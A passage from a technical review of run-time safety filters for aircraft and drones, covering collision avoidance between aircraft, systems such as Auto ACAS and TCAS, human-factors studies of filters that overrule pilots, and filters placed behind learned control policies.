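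None of the 14 test points involved another aircraft. The boundaries were fixed lines and altitudes that the filter knew in advance, whereas another aircraft moves and may turn toward the jet while the jet is recovering. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work. It would need an evasive backup maneuver and a margin based on the distance between the two aircraft. Molnar and colleagues, whose team shares two members with Singletary's, have combined geofencing with avoiding other aircraft, but only in simulation and with an optimization-based filter.

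## Keeping aircraft apart when they cannot stop

Unlike a wall or a geofence, another aircraft moves, and its pilot may turn toward a collision as easily as away from one. The separation between two aircraft therefore depends partly on commands that a filter on one of them does not control. Fixed-wing aircraft also cannot stop in midair as the drone can, because they need speed to produce lift, so they have to avoid each other mainly by changing direction.

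### Two aircraft head on

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 200 m/s, and must stay at least 150 m apart. At a bank angle of 60°, each turns with a radius r of about 2,350 m. After flying a distance s along such a turn, an aircraft has moved sideways by roughly s²/(2r).

If only one aircraft turns, it has to move the whole 150 m aside, which takes about 840 m of flight. The other aircraft covers 840 m in the same time, so the turn must begin when the two are about 1.7 km apart. If both turn right, each has to move only 75 m aside, which takes about 600 m of flight, so a separation of 1.2 km is enough. These figures exclude the time needed to roll into the turn. The gap closes at 400 m/s, so each second of delay adds about 400 m to the separation needed.

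The shorter distance is safe only if the other pilot also turns right. If one aircraft starts its turn at 1.2 km and the other flies straight, they pass about 75 m apart. If the other turns left, both aircraft move to the same side and collide.

A more cautious filter could assume only that the other aircraft flies no faster than 200 m/s. After t seconds, the intruder could then be anywhere within 200t meters of its starting point. The first aircraft can turn through about 135°, until it is flying directly away from that point. To stay 150 m outside the growing circle, it has to start turning when the intruder is about 5.7 km away. The distance actually needed is somewhat shorter, because the intruder could reach parts of the circle only by changing direction instantly. An intruder faster than the first aircraft could eventually catch up, however early the turn began.

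| Assumption about the other aircraft | Distance at which the turn must begin (km) | Time before the aircraft would meet (s) |
|---|---|---|
| It also turns right | 1.2 | 3 |
| It flies straight on | 1.7 | 4 |
| It may do anything at up to 200 m/s | 5.7 | 14 |

The strongest guarantee is the least practical, because fighter pilots could not practice close combat with a filter that turned them away 14 seconds early.

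The maneuver also has to end in a safe state. If the distance between two aircraft is not shrinking, it will not shrink as long as both hold their course and speed. Diverging flight is therefore a natural backup set. The aircraft could also circle, but this needs more room, because at this speed and bank angle the centers of the two circles would have to be about 4.9 km apart. Both options fail if the other aircraft departs from the assumed path.

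### A barrier that can make an aircraft turn

Molnar and colleagues designed optimization-based filters for an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft and stay inside a geofence. Their model has seven variables: three for position, three for the roll, pitch and heading angles, and one for speed. The filter can change the forward acceleration, the roll rate and the pitch rate. The model assumes that the aircraft flies exactly where its nose points, and it makes the turning rate depend on the bank angle φ, the pitch angle θ and the speed V:

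ω = (g/V) sin φ cos θ

When the wings are level, the turning rate ω is zero. A roll command changes the direction of flight only by changing the bank angle, which changes the turning rate. Acceleration and pitch commands change the velocity directly.

The collision margin h is the distance to the other aircraft minus 30 m, and the margin for each flat geofence boundary is the distance to it minus 15 m. The filter merges these margins with the smooth minimum described earlier. With three limits and the smoothing that Molnar and colleagues chose, the merged value can be as much as 157 m below the true minimum, which happens when all three margins are equal.

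These margins depend only on position, so the first construction turns them into a higher-order barrier, like the one for the drone:

h_e = h + (1/γ) dh/dt, with γ = 0.1 per second

Keeping h_e at zero or more limits the closing speed to a tenth of the margin per second. In the head-on example, with the aircraft closing at 400 m/s, the filter would have to act while they are more than 4 km apart. If only one aircraft turned, at 60° of bank, it could keep a 30 m separation by starting the turn when they are about 750 m apart.

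In the simulation, another aircraft approached from the right, on course to collide after 25 s. The filter made the controlled aircraft speed up and climb, then let it return to its course. The filter never commanded a roll, because h_e depends on velocity but not on bank angle, so the roll command does not appear in the barrier condition. Without roll commands, the filter slowed the aircraft to a stop in front of a vertical geofence, which satisfies the equations but is impossible for a real airplane.

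The second construction, called backstepping, brings the roll command into the condition. It first calculates a turning rate ω_s that would keep the aircraft safe, and then subtracts a penalty for any difference from the actual turning rate:

h_b = h_e − (ω_s − ω)²/(2μ)

The constant μ sets the size of the penalty. Since ω depends on the bank angle, a roll command now changes the margin. Because h_b is never larger than h_e, keeping h_b at zero or more also satisfies the original limits.

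Molnar and colleagues tested this barrier with the same intruder and two geofence boundaries. The aircraft accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the intruder, then turned right and flew parallel to the geofence. The filter never released control, because the original course would have crossed the boundary.

The third method leaves the aircraft model out of the barrier. It calculates a safe velocity from position alone and passes it to the aircraft's existing flight controller. The proof requires the flight controller to reduce its tracking error faster than the barrier lets the margin shrink. This method also kept the aircraft safe, by slowing and turning it, but needed larger commands than the backstepping filter. The aircraft did not climb or descend because the other aircraft was at the same altitude and the calculation favored neither direction. The method's advantage is that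 designers can add it without repeating the lengthy backstepping derivation or changing the low-level flight controls.

The team then tried the backstepping filter on a more realistic model of the X-62A, based on flight data, with a neural network issuing the commands. The filter used a much simpler model but still kept the X-62A from hitting the other aircraft. The simulation would also stop if the aircraft broke limits such as those on angle of attack and load factor. The designers met these limits, like those on commands, by tuning the filter, so the proof does not cover them.

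All of these simulations gave the filter the other aircraft's motion. The margin h_e depends on the other aircraft's velocity, so its rate of change depends on that aircraft's acceleration. If the other aircraft turned unexpectedly, a filter that assumed straight flight would calculate the wrong limit. The guarantee covers a moving obstacle with a known path, which is easier to avoid than an aircraft whose pilot may change course.

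### A box around every possible path

*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, describes a filter that keeps two drones apart and includes some uncertainty in the prediction itself. The filter calculates a *reachable set* instead of simulating a single recovery path. This set contains every state the drones could reach under the backup controller if disturbances stay within specified bounds.

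The drones move in one vertical plane. The model's eight variables are the horizontal and vertical velocities of both drones, their roll angles, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them. The backup controller imitates springs with friction, pulling the drones toward an arrangement 1 m apart horizontally and 1 m apart vertically. The backup set is a small region around that arrangement, with both drones hovering.

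At each control step, the filter does the following:

1. It calculates a box that encloses the reachable set at several moments over the next second. One simulation with twice as many variables is enough, because it tracks only the lowest and highest corners of the box. This works if engineers can separate the effects that increase each variable from those that decrease it, a property called *mixed monotonicity*.
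2. It finds the moment at which the box lies deepest inside the backup set, and uses that depth as the margin.
3. It looks for the nearest commands that keep the margin from shrinking too fast under every extreme disturbance. If there are none, it outputs the backup commands.

Simulating the backup maneuver also avoids a problem with higher-order barriers. A hovering drone has to tilt before its thrust can push it sideways, so while it is level, neither thrust nor roll rate immediately affects its horizontal acceleration. A one-second simulation captures both the tilt and the sideways motion that follows.

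In the flight experiment, an unsafe controller commanded two 700-gram quadrotors to fly to the same point. The drones moved toward it but settled on either side of it, a safe distance apart. The margin fell from about 0.03 toward zero without becoming negative. Each calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on the drones' onboard computers. That would allow up to 250 updates a second, though the team ran the filter at 100.

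The experiment is good evidence that the filter is fast enough, but weaker evidence that it handles disturbances. The guarantee covers vertical disturbances only up to 0.0001 m/s², which for a 700-gram drone is a force equal to the weight of about 7 milligrams. Even a slight draft could exceed that. The drones also flew indoors, where motion-capture cameras measured their positions.

The margin also tests only whether the box reaches the backup set. Unlike the F-16 filter's margin, it has no term for what happens on the way, so designers must separately ensure that no approved recovery flies one drone into the other.

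Adding drones sharply increases the computation, because the filter evaluates every corner of the box. Eight variables give 256 corners. A third drone in the same plane would add five variables and raise the number to 8,192. Llanes and Coogan later adapted the method to one drone and fixed obstacles in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*. Their backup maneuver slows the drone and returns it to the position where the prediction began.

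### Deciding who gives way

The two-drone filter chooses the commands for both vehicles in one calculation, so the commands cannot conflict. Two aircraft with separate filters need another way to divide the work of avoiding each other.

One option is a right-of-way rule, under which one aircraft holds its course and the other avoids it. In the head-on example, this requires the longer distance of 1.7 km. Another option is to divide the barrier condition between the aircraft, since both aircraft's commands affect how fast the margin shrinks. If each filter limits its own aircraft's contribution to half of the permitted rate, the total stays within the limit, and neither filter needs the other aircraft's command as an input. But if only one aircraft has a filter, that filter enforces only its half of the condition, which is not enough to ensure safety.

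Aircraft can also agree on a direction by exchanging messages. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how this works in TCAS, the warning system on airliners, and its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Each aircraft's transponder has a fixed numerical address. The aircraft with the lower address chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not climb". The second aircraft then picks the best maneuver the restriction allows. A joint calculation could find a better pair of maneuvers, but this method needs less communication and works between aircraft with different systems.

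Vertical coordination is simple, since one aircraft should go up and the other down. For turns, the best combination depends on how the aircraft are approaching each other. Two aircraft meeting head on should both turn right or both turn left. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, neither rule always works, so ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, looks up the turn restriction in a separate table.

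Coordination makes a large difference. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft had it, and about 62 if both had it and their pilots responded. The larger reduction depends on both crews following their advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instructions instead of its TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided.

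When the other aircraft sends no plan, a system has to predict its path from position and velocity. A fighter can quickly leave that predicted path. A jet that begins to accelerate sideways at 5 g is about 220 m from its predicted straight path after three seconds, which is more than the separation in the head-on example. Designers can allow for this by making the filter act earlier, or they can let it act late and accept that it will fail to avoid some intruders.

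### Nine maneuvers for a fighter

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) for fighters in mock combat. It acts late and has the same priorities as Auto GCAS, which rank noninterference above preventing collisions.

Training rules generally keep fighters at least 500 feet (152 m) apart. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) explains that a system that always preserved that distance would sometimes interfere before a pilot had broken any rule. Auto ACAS therefore aims for a smaller miss distance that still allows for the size of the aircraft and for errors in position and prediction. Most of its maneuvers last two to three seconds.

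Each aircraft can choose from nine maneuvers:

| Maneuver | Number of versions | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Roll and pull | 7 | changes its bank angle by 0°, or by 30°, 60° or 90° to either side, and pulls 5 g |
| Bunt | 1 | keeps its bank angle and pushes the nose down at −0.5 g |
| Maintain | 1 | keeps its present bank angle and load factor |

The "maintain" maneuver lets one aircraft continue while another gets out of the way. It can also be the best choice for a pilot who is already turning hard in a useful direction.

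At any moment, each aircraft's software evaluates three of the nine maneuvers: the best one found so far and two alternatives. It excludes maneuvers that suit the situation poorly or that pilots would find unnatural. If two aircraft meet nearly head on, for example, it removes the left turns so that both aircraft turn right.

The software predicts where each maneuver would take the aircraft over the next 4.5 seconds and sends the predictions to the other aircraft. To save bandwidth, a message contains only four points along the path and the velocities at its ends, and the receiving computer fits a smooth curve to them. Each aircraft then scores every combination of maneuvers by the predicted distances between aircraft. With four aircraft and three maneuvers each, there are 81 combinations.

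No aircraft is in charge, but they should all reach the same answer because they use the same data. However, messages take time and some never arrive. If every aircraft reconsidered its choice at each processing step, it would often be responding to a plan that another had already dropped. The designers therefore let the software change maneuvers only at intervals. Between decisions, it keeps the same candidate maneuvers and updates their predicted paths.

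The system surrounds each chosen path with a cone that widens as the prediction becomes less certain. It starts the maneuvers when two cones touch. If the cones already overlap, the system does nothing, because the chosen maneuvers may conflict and steer one aircraft into another. A coordination failure can therefore leave both pilots unprotected when a collision is near. The system returns control once the aircraft are separating, or after 4.5 seconds at most. It also stays off when aircraft deliberately fly in close formation.

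Auto ACAS can respond to aircraft that don't have it by using radar or position reports from their training equipment, but it has to estimate their paths. Depending on the data, it extends the other aircraft's current velocity in a straight line, includes a measured acceleration, or assumes a steady turn. Turner and colleagues count the other pilot's unknown intentions as added uncertainty, and they say the system is mainly meant to protect aircraft that cooperate.

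Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, described a related method at the start of the work. In Sundqvist, Persson and colleagues' *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering*, each aircraft sends the others its planned escape path and the space it claims around that path. While the paths are far enough apart, each aircraft's computer stores its own path for use in an escape. When the paths get too close, the computer flies the stored one. This is the same principle as keeping the last verified recovery plan, except that the plans of several aircraft must remain compatible.

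### From the first tests to a missing data link

Lockheed Martin (2003) reported that five pilots flew 287 test runs against simulated targets over six F-16 flights. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*, two real F-16s flew toward each other several times in August 2003, and the system separated them every time without help from the pilots. Turner and colleagues, however, report that this early version had data link failures, made maneuvers that pilots did not always accept, and had trouble with rapidly changing encounters.

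The nine-maneuver version first took control of an aircraft in tests described in *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* (Mowry, 2013). It performed 29 automatic maneuvers over five missions. One aircraft held its position while the X-62A, then designated the NF-16D, approached it. The crews kept some difference in altitude and set a 500-foot safety bubble, so their survival never depended on the system. The system avoided the collisions, but the pilots disagreed about whether it had chosen the maneuver an average pilot would have flown.

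Auto ACAS alone could choose a maneuver that avoids another jet but hits the ground. Pushing the nose down, for example, is a reasonable escape at 20,000 feet but not at 500. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) therefore combines Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS and rules out escapes into terrain. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Completes Integrated Collision Avoidance Tests* describes a case where two F-16s approached each other through a mountain valley. With high ground on both sides, the system pulled the jet up.

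The Air Force Test Pilot School first evaluated the system in September 2015. A larger program began the following May and had completed 17 flights and 33.5 flight hours by early August, according to *AW vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016), a blog's copy of an Aviation Week report. Another copied report, *ACAS for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017), describes a run at 20,000 feet. One F-16 started 4,000 feet behind another and 200 feet below it, then caught up by flying at 390 knots while the leader flew at 300. The system pushed the nose of the pursuing jet down and pulled the leader up. The test pilot said that tiny differences in altitude had determined which jet went up and which went down. This is harmless if both computers reach the same decision, but they have to exchange their plans because a small measurement error could otherwise send both jets in the same direction.

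The 2017 tests were successful, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the data link they used was not suitable for operational aircraft. The system needed a link that was both fast and encrypted. The laboratory was also developing a version for the F-35 with the United Kingdom and planned flight tests for summer 2022, but expected the data link to remain an obstacle afterward.

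Midair collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, second only to flying into the ground. The Defense Department has projected that Auto ICAS on F-16s and F-35s would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040. However, Lockheed Martin's program manager said in Aviation Week's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16* that there was no official requirement for it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes the system and its awards for the Air Force Research Laboratory but does not mention any operational use. So although Auto ICAS has worked in flight, it has no service record like that of Auto GCAS.

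### Advice to airline pilots

TCAS and ACAS X solve a similar problem but respond much more slowly, because they normally only advise the crew and must allow time for the crew to react. TCAS assumes a five-second delay. Two aircraft closing at 400 m/s get 2 km closer in that time, which is more than the distance at which one of them would have to start its turn in the head-on example.

TCAS first projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If they would pass too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues where that requirement is 400 feet, stopping the climb is not enough but descending at 1,500 feet per minute is, so TCAS issues that advisory rather than one for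 2,500 feet per minute.

This logic depends on many hand-written rules, which are hard to adjust without side effects. As traffic grew denser, TCAS also began to issue too many unnecessary alerts. ACAS X replaces the rules with a precomputed table. The table lists the expected penalty of each possible advisory for every combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds, previous advisory and time until the aircraft meet horizontally. A collision has a very large penalty, while an alert or a change of advisory has a small one. The computation works backward from the moment of collision, as a Hamilton–Jacobi filter's does, but it assumes that the intruder accelerates randomly rather than in the worst possible way.

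ACAS X's table minimizes an average penalty and does not define a set of states that the aircraft can never leave. ACAS X may delay its advisory when the intruder is at almost the same altitude, because a moment later it will be clearer whether to go above or below. It may also give no advisory when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision. A filter that must keep the aircraft safe against every permitted motion of the intruder cannot wait if waiting would remove the aircraft's last escape.

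In flight, sensors don't give the exact state, so ACAS X weighs several possible states by their probability before choosing an advisory. If several aircraft are close, it picks the advisory whose worst outcome across all of them is least bad. Versions for unmanned aircraft can also recommend turns, which helps aircraft that climb slowly.

Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system, and jet transports now have about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours. The rate in US general aviation, which includes private flying, is about one per 4 million hours. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference to the scarcity of such systems in small aircraft, busy traffic around airports, and pilots' reliance on seeing and avoiding each other.

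## How pilots and operators work with a filter that can overrule them

A safety filter's guarantee holds for any command source, including a person. But people react when a filter overrules them. A pilot who notices that the aircraft is no longer following the stick may push harder, let go or switch the filter off. Over many flights, the pilot may also come to rely on the filter. And sometimes the pilot has information that the filter lacks, for example that a sensor has failed.

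The safety proof is consistent with all of these reactions, so it can't be used to predict any of them. The evidence for them comes from experiments, most of which were run in simulators and included few trained pilots.

### Pushing harder against the limit

Suppose the drone from the earlier examples has a blended filter with β = 0.3. When the margin is 2.3 m, the filter gives the pilot's and the backup's commands equal weight. If the pilot asks for a gentle forward acceleration of 1 m/s² and the backup commands full braking at −5 m/s², the drone brakes at 2 m/s². The pilot notices it slowing and pushes the stick all the way forward. The two commands cancel, and the drone coasts toward the wall. Its margin shrinks two-thirds faster than before. The drone still stops in time, but it has to brake harder later, which makes the approach rougher. The bouncing near the altitude limits in the F-16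 tests came from a similar conflict between the pilot's commands and the backup maneuver.

With an optimization-based filter, pushing the stick harder has no effect once the command has reached the limit, so the pilot may leave the stick full forward while the drone moves slowly. If the drone then drifts past the end of the wall, the limit disappears, the filter passes the whole command at once, and the drone accelerates forward at 5 m/s². This breaks no safety limit, but it may surprise the pilot.

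Engineers can analyze the person and the filter as a single feedback loop. *Stable Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs via Small L2 Gain* (2021) does this for drone operators who feel the filter's corrections as a force on the stick. The force moves the operator's hand, which changes the command, which changes the force. The method limits how much signals can grow around this loop, so that disturbances die out. It is meant to keep the whole system stable as well as safe. Unlike the safety proof, this stability argument depends on a bound on how strongly the operator reacts.

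### Taking control suddenly or gradually

A last-moment takeover can come as a shock, while a gradual filter has to interfere earlier and more often.

*Safety with Agency* compared the two approaches with 83 people in a car-racing simulator: 29 drove with a filter that took over completely at the last moment, 29 drove with a filter that made the smallest change it calculated to be sufficient, and 25 had no filter. Both filters used the same neural network to estimate safety. Participants drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition and five more without help. The researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so that expecting help would not explain a difference between groups.

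The gentler filter in effect blended the driver's command with the fallback's. It tested 2,000 commands on the line between the two and chose the acceptable one closest to the driver's. The designers had also tried searching all possible commands, but errors in the neural network made the results less safe.

Drivers with the gentler filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. The gentler filter and the last-moment filter did not differ significantly in safety. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car, so the safety benefit came mainly from keeping drivers on the track.

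The filters differed more clearly in how the drive felt. The gentler filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but it changed the driver's inputs less on average (0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where going from no braking to full braking is a change of 2). Drivers with the gentler filter reported a stronger sense of control, a smoother drive and more satisfaction than drivers with the last-moment filter. Their ratings for control and smoothness were not significantly different from those of unassisted drivers, but the unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings on both, and a moderate difference could go undetected in groups of this size.

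These drivers seem to have minded large interventions more than frequent ones. Auto GCAS takes the opposite approach, with a late, hard recovery. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a racing driver encounters the filter at nearly every corner, while a fighter pilot may never experience a real Auto GCAS recovery. Gradual intervention therefore suits limits that a pilot approaches routinely, and sudden takeover suits rare emergencies.

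The study also looked for over-reliance. After the researchers removed the filters, both assisted groups became slower, while the group that never had one kept improving. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that assistance slowed learning. Most participants had ordinary driving experience but had never raced, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel a jolt.

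### Telling the pilot what the filter is doing

The Auto GCAS requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list include notifying the pilot when a recovery begins and ends. Designers can do this with a display, a sound or a force on the stick.

A display can show the size and direction of a correction. In the racing study, horizontal arrows showed changes to the steering and vertical arrows showed changes to the throttle and brakes, with longer arrows for larger changes. A pilot who is looking elsewhere will miss the display but can still hear an alert, although a spoken "pull up" doesn't convey how hard to pull. The racing study left out sound because it might distract drivers at high speed. Everyone who drove with a filter saw the arrows, so the study can't separate the arrows' effect from the filter's.

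Stick force shows direction and size without using the eyes or ears. Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019), in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, calculated the safe command closest to the operator's, as an optimization-based filter does, but did not send it to the drone. Instead, they turned the difference into a force:

F = K(u_safe − u_des)

The stick pushes the operator's hand toward the nearest safe command and applies no force when the command is already safe. The constant K sets the strength of the force. The drone always follows the operator's command.

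Twelve participants flew a simulated drone through a virtual hallway 2 m wide, passing over five targets. Each made eight flights in each of three conditions, for 96 flights per condition. The drone crashed in 3 flights with the barrier-based force, 23 with no force, and 25 with an older method that pushes directly away from the most dangerous obstacle, even when the drone is hovering safely beside it.

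Participants also reported less effort, physical demand and time pressure with the barrier-based force than in either other condition. Their ratings of frustration and of their own performance did not differ significantly across conditions. In flights that reached the last target, they were about as fast with the barrier-based force as with none, but this comparison excludes crashes, which were far more common without the force. The drone also flew at a fixed height in a hallway whose layout the software knew.

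The three remaining crashes show the risk of leaving the final decision with the operator, since a working filter could have prevented them by changing the command. But Zhang and colleagues point out that changing commands may make it harder for operators to understand how their actions affect the drone. Designers can have the filter both change the command and push the stick, so that operators feel where the filter's command differs from their own. *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy* (2024) covers this combination for drones.

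Two recent studies of remotely operated robots support giving operators such cues. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), assistance without guidance cues sometimes failed to reduce disagreement between operator and robot, and in one scenario disagreement was worse than with no assistance. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the version with cues. Seven liked a force-feedback device best, and five preferred a joystick. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that participants rated control and safety higher when the assistance included barrier functions. Assistance without them tended to increase collisions in cluttered spaces.

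People rarely experience an intervention in tests with real drones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), participants made ten landings with an AI assistant and ten without. A separate safety system warned them and then took control if the drone was about to leave a circular area 6.8 m across. Only one participant triggered it, by accident while flying without the assistant, and one case is too few to show how people react to a takeover.

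### Giving control back

When a filter returns control, the pilot may still be holding the stick where it was when the filter took over. If the pilot was pushing the nose down, the aircraft could dive again. To guard against a sudden command, the filter could wait until the stick is near its center, return control gradually over a second or two, or require the pilot to press a button. Each option also delays a pilot who has recovered and needs to maneuver.

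If the pilot is still unconscious when Auto GCAS returns control, the jet may descend again, and the same test would trigger another recovery unless a blocking condition applied. A blended filter has no separate handover, so the pilot regains control by turning away from the limit, as in the F-16 tests. A pilot who did not know this might keep pushing toward the limit and conclude that the controls had failed.

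### Operators who choose where to fly but do not steer

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied operators who command an aircraft through an automated pilot. Participants sat in a simulated aircraft cabin, looked for ships on a map and clicked where they wanted the automated pilot to fly. Some ships had weapon zones that damaged the aircraft if it entered them.

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, report results from 27 participants. Twenty-two had no flight experience, four had less than ten hours and one held a license. They worked with four versions of the automated pilot:

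- *Waypoint* flew wherever the operator clicked, even into a weapon zone.
- *Collaborative* treated each click as a request and sometimes refused it without explanation.
- *Collision avoidance* used barrier functions to keep the aircraft out of weapon zones and showed its planned detour on the map.
- *Search optimization* proposed a search pattern for the operator to accept or reject.

Each participant flew every version twice, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones.

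*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) compares the waypoint and collision avoidance versions in more detail. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence.

With few ships, the aircraft took little damage in either version. With many ships, the barrier functions reduced typical damage but made missions longer. When weapon zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, the quadratic program sometimes had no solution, and the aircraft flew on into a zone with no alarm. The paper's plot for this condition shows five unusually high damage scores caused by these failures and omits five others that were too extreme to fit. The condition had only about 27 flights, so serious damage was not rare.

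The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators knew what was happening around them, with one question after each flight. With many ships, 70.3% answered correctly after the waypoint version and 44.4% after the collision avoidance version. Operators may have stopped keeping track of ships they no longer had to avoid. But part of the gap could also come from the difficulty of the questions, which differed between versions. In the paper's examples, participants had to recall the number of enemy ships after the waypoint flight and the emptiest quarter of the map after the collision avoidance flight. Participants looked at the control station just as much in both versions, so looking at the display did not ensure that they understood the situation.

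With many ships, situation awareness was highest in the search optimization version, which required operators to review a plan before accepting it. The collaborative version caused the most frustration, which participants blamed on its unexplained refusals. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly among the four versions.

In interviews, participants liked not having to worry about weapon zones, but those who experienced a failure trusted the system less afterward. Most would have been reluctant to trust it close to enemy ships in real life. Participants also complained that the aircraft did not turn as soon as they clicked. It could not turn instantly, but the map showed a straight line to the new destination. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curved path the aircraft will fly.

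### A barrier that follows the operator's gaze

The same group then tried to reduce the extra mission time. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) used the operator's gaze to adjust α, the constant that sets how fast the safety margin may shrink.

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. α rose gradually while they looked at the control station, to as much as 100 times its lowest value, and fell while they looked elsewhere. A higher α lets the aircraft approach a weapon zone faster and turn away later, but it doesn't change the zone's boundary. The aircraft should stay outside the zone at any value of α if an allowed command always exists. The paper assumes that such a command always exists and leaves the proof to future work.

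The 21 participants had no experience of this kind of mission, although five held at least a private pilot license. The ships did not move. All participants flew with no barrier, with a fixed barrier and with the gaze-adjusted one:

| Automated pilot | Mean mission time (s) | Median mission time (s) | Aircraft damage | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 229.2 | 217.4 | common, especially with more ships | highest |
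| Fixed barrier | 367.4 | 357.0 | almost none | lowest |
| Gaze-adjusted barrier | 241.3 | 223.4 | almost none | in between |

The fixed barrier increased the mean mission time by 60%, while the gaze-adjusted barrier increased it by only 5%. Both prevented nearly all damage. The remaining damage occurred when a participant chose a new destination while the aircraft was flying at full speed at the edge of a zone, which left the quadratic program without a solution.

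The experiment doesn't show that tracking gaze caused the improvement. The fixed barrier used the lowest α in the gaze-adjusted barrier's range, so the gaze-adjusted barrier was always at least as permissive. A fixed barrier with a higher α might have saved just as much time without the glasses. Testing one would show whether the time savings came from tracking gaze or from the higher α.

Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. The system treated looking out of the window or at the radio panel as distraction, even though participants had to report enemy ships by radio. An operator can stare at a display without taking in what it shows, as the earlier experiment suggests. The display also did not show which barrier was active, so the aircraft might have seemed to handle the same situation differently from one moment to the next.

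### Whether the pilot should have the last word

Pilots are more likely to accept a filter they can switch off. Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on why pilots avoid automation. Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on how often the system activated unnecessarily, how closely its recovery maneuver resembled the one they would fly, and whether training had demonstrated its reliability. Hobbs and colleagues add that the off switch was also important for trust.

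The pilot may also be right when the filter overrules them. A faulty sensor can make a filter steer a healthy aircraft toward the ground, as automatic trim software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In other emergencies, the sensors work but the filter's limits no longer fit the situation. Suppose a drone's battery is failing over a crowd and the nearest empty field lies outside its geofence. The pilot should cross the geofence, but a filter with no data about the crowd would prevent it.

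The case against an override depends on what has gone wrong with the pilot. An override does no harm if the pilot is unconscious, because the pilot will not use it. But it should require a deliberate action, such as holding down a switch, because a slumped body could push on the stick.

Disorientation is harder to deal with. The F-22 pilot who rolled past vertical in cloud over Alaska was conscious and could have canceled the recovery. A correct recovery can feel like a malfunction to a disoriented pilot. A recovery based on faulty sensor data can feel much the same, and checking the cockpit instruments may not help because they may use the same sensor.

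A pilot override prevents losses only if pilots cancel more bad recoveries than good ones. Suppose that in 100 activations, 98 would save the aircraft and two, caused by bad data, would crash it. Two aircraft are lost without an override. Pilots with an override might cancel both bad recoveries, but if they also cancel two of the 98 good ones, the number of losses is the same. The override therefore helps only if they wrongly cancel fewer than about 2% of good recoveries. If better sensor checks reduced bad activations to one in 1,000, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%. Reliable sensor checks therefore weaken the case for an override, although they don't help when the filter's limits are wrong.

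The calculation also leaves out pilots who would refuse to fly with a filter they could not cancel. A temporary override may be the best compromise for them. It suspends protection only while the pilot holds a switch, whereas an off switch can leave the aircraft unprotected for the rest of the flight. Designers could also let pilots override only some limits. Crossing a geofence may be reasonable in an emergency, but a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into terrain.

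An override helps little if the pilot doesn't know when to use it. When the barrier functions failed, the Georgia Tech operators could still have sent the aircraft to a new destination, but some did not notice in time.

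## Putting the filter behind a learned policy

A safety filter checks only the command and the state it would lead to, so engineers can use the same filter to supervise a neural network or a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers have tried to prove the networks themselves safe, but the networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

The computer can also simulate what a network will do next, as gatekeeper does, but this can't replace the check that a recovery is still possible. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter can switch too late if it simulates only the untrusted controller and takes over when the simulated path hits something. Suppose the drone from the earlier examples is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a network commands full forward, and the filter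 simulates the network half a second ahead. The filter first predicts a collision when the drone is 8 m from the wall and flying at 14.8 m/s, but stopping from that speed takes 22 m.

Even a correct filter doesn't make the policy good at its task, and it can make a good policy worse.

### Adding the filter after training

Engineers often train such policies by reinforcement learning. The policy tries commands in a simulator, and software adjusts it to collect more reward. If the engineers add a filter only at deployment, the policy has to control a system that differs from the one it trained on, because the filter stops some of its commands from taking effect.

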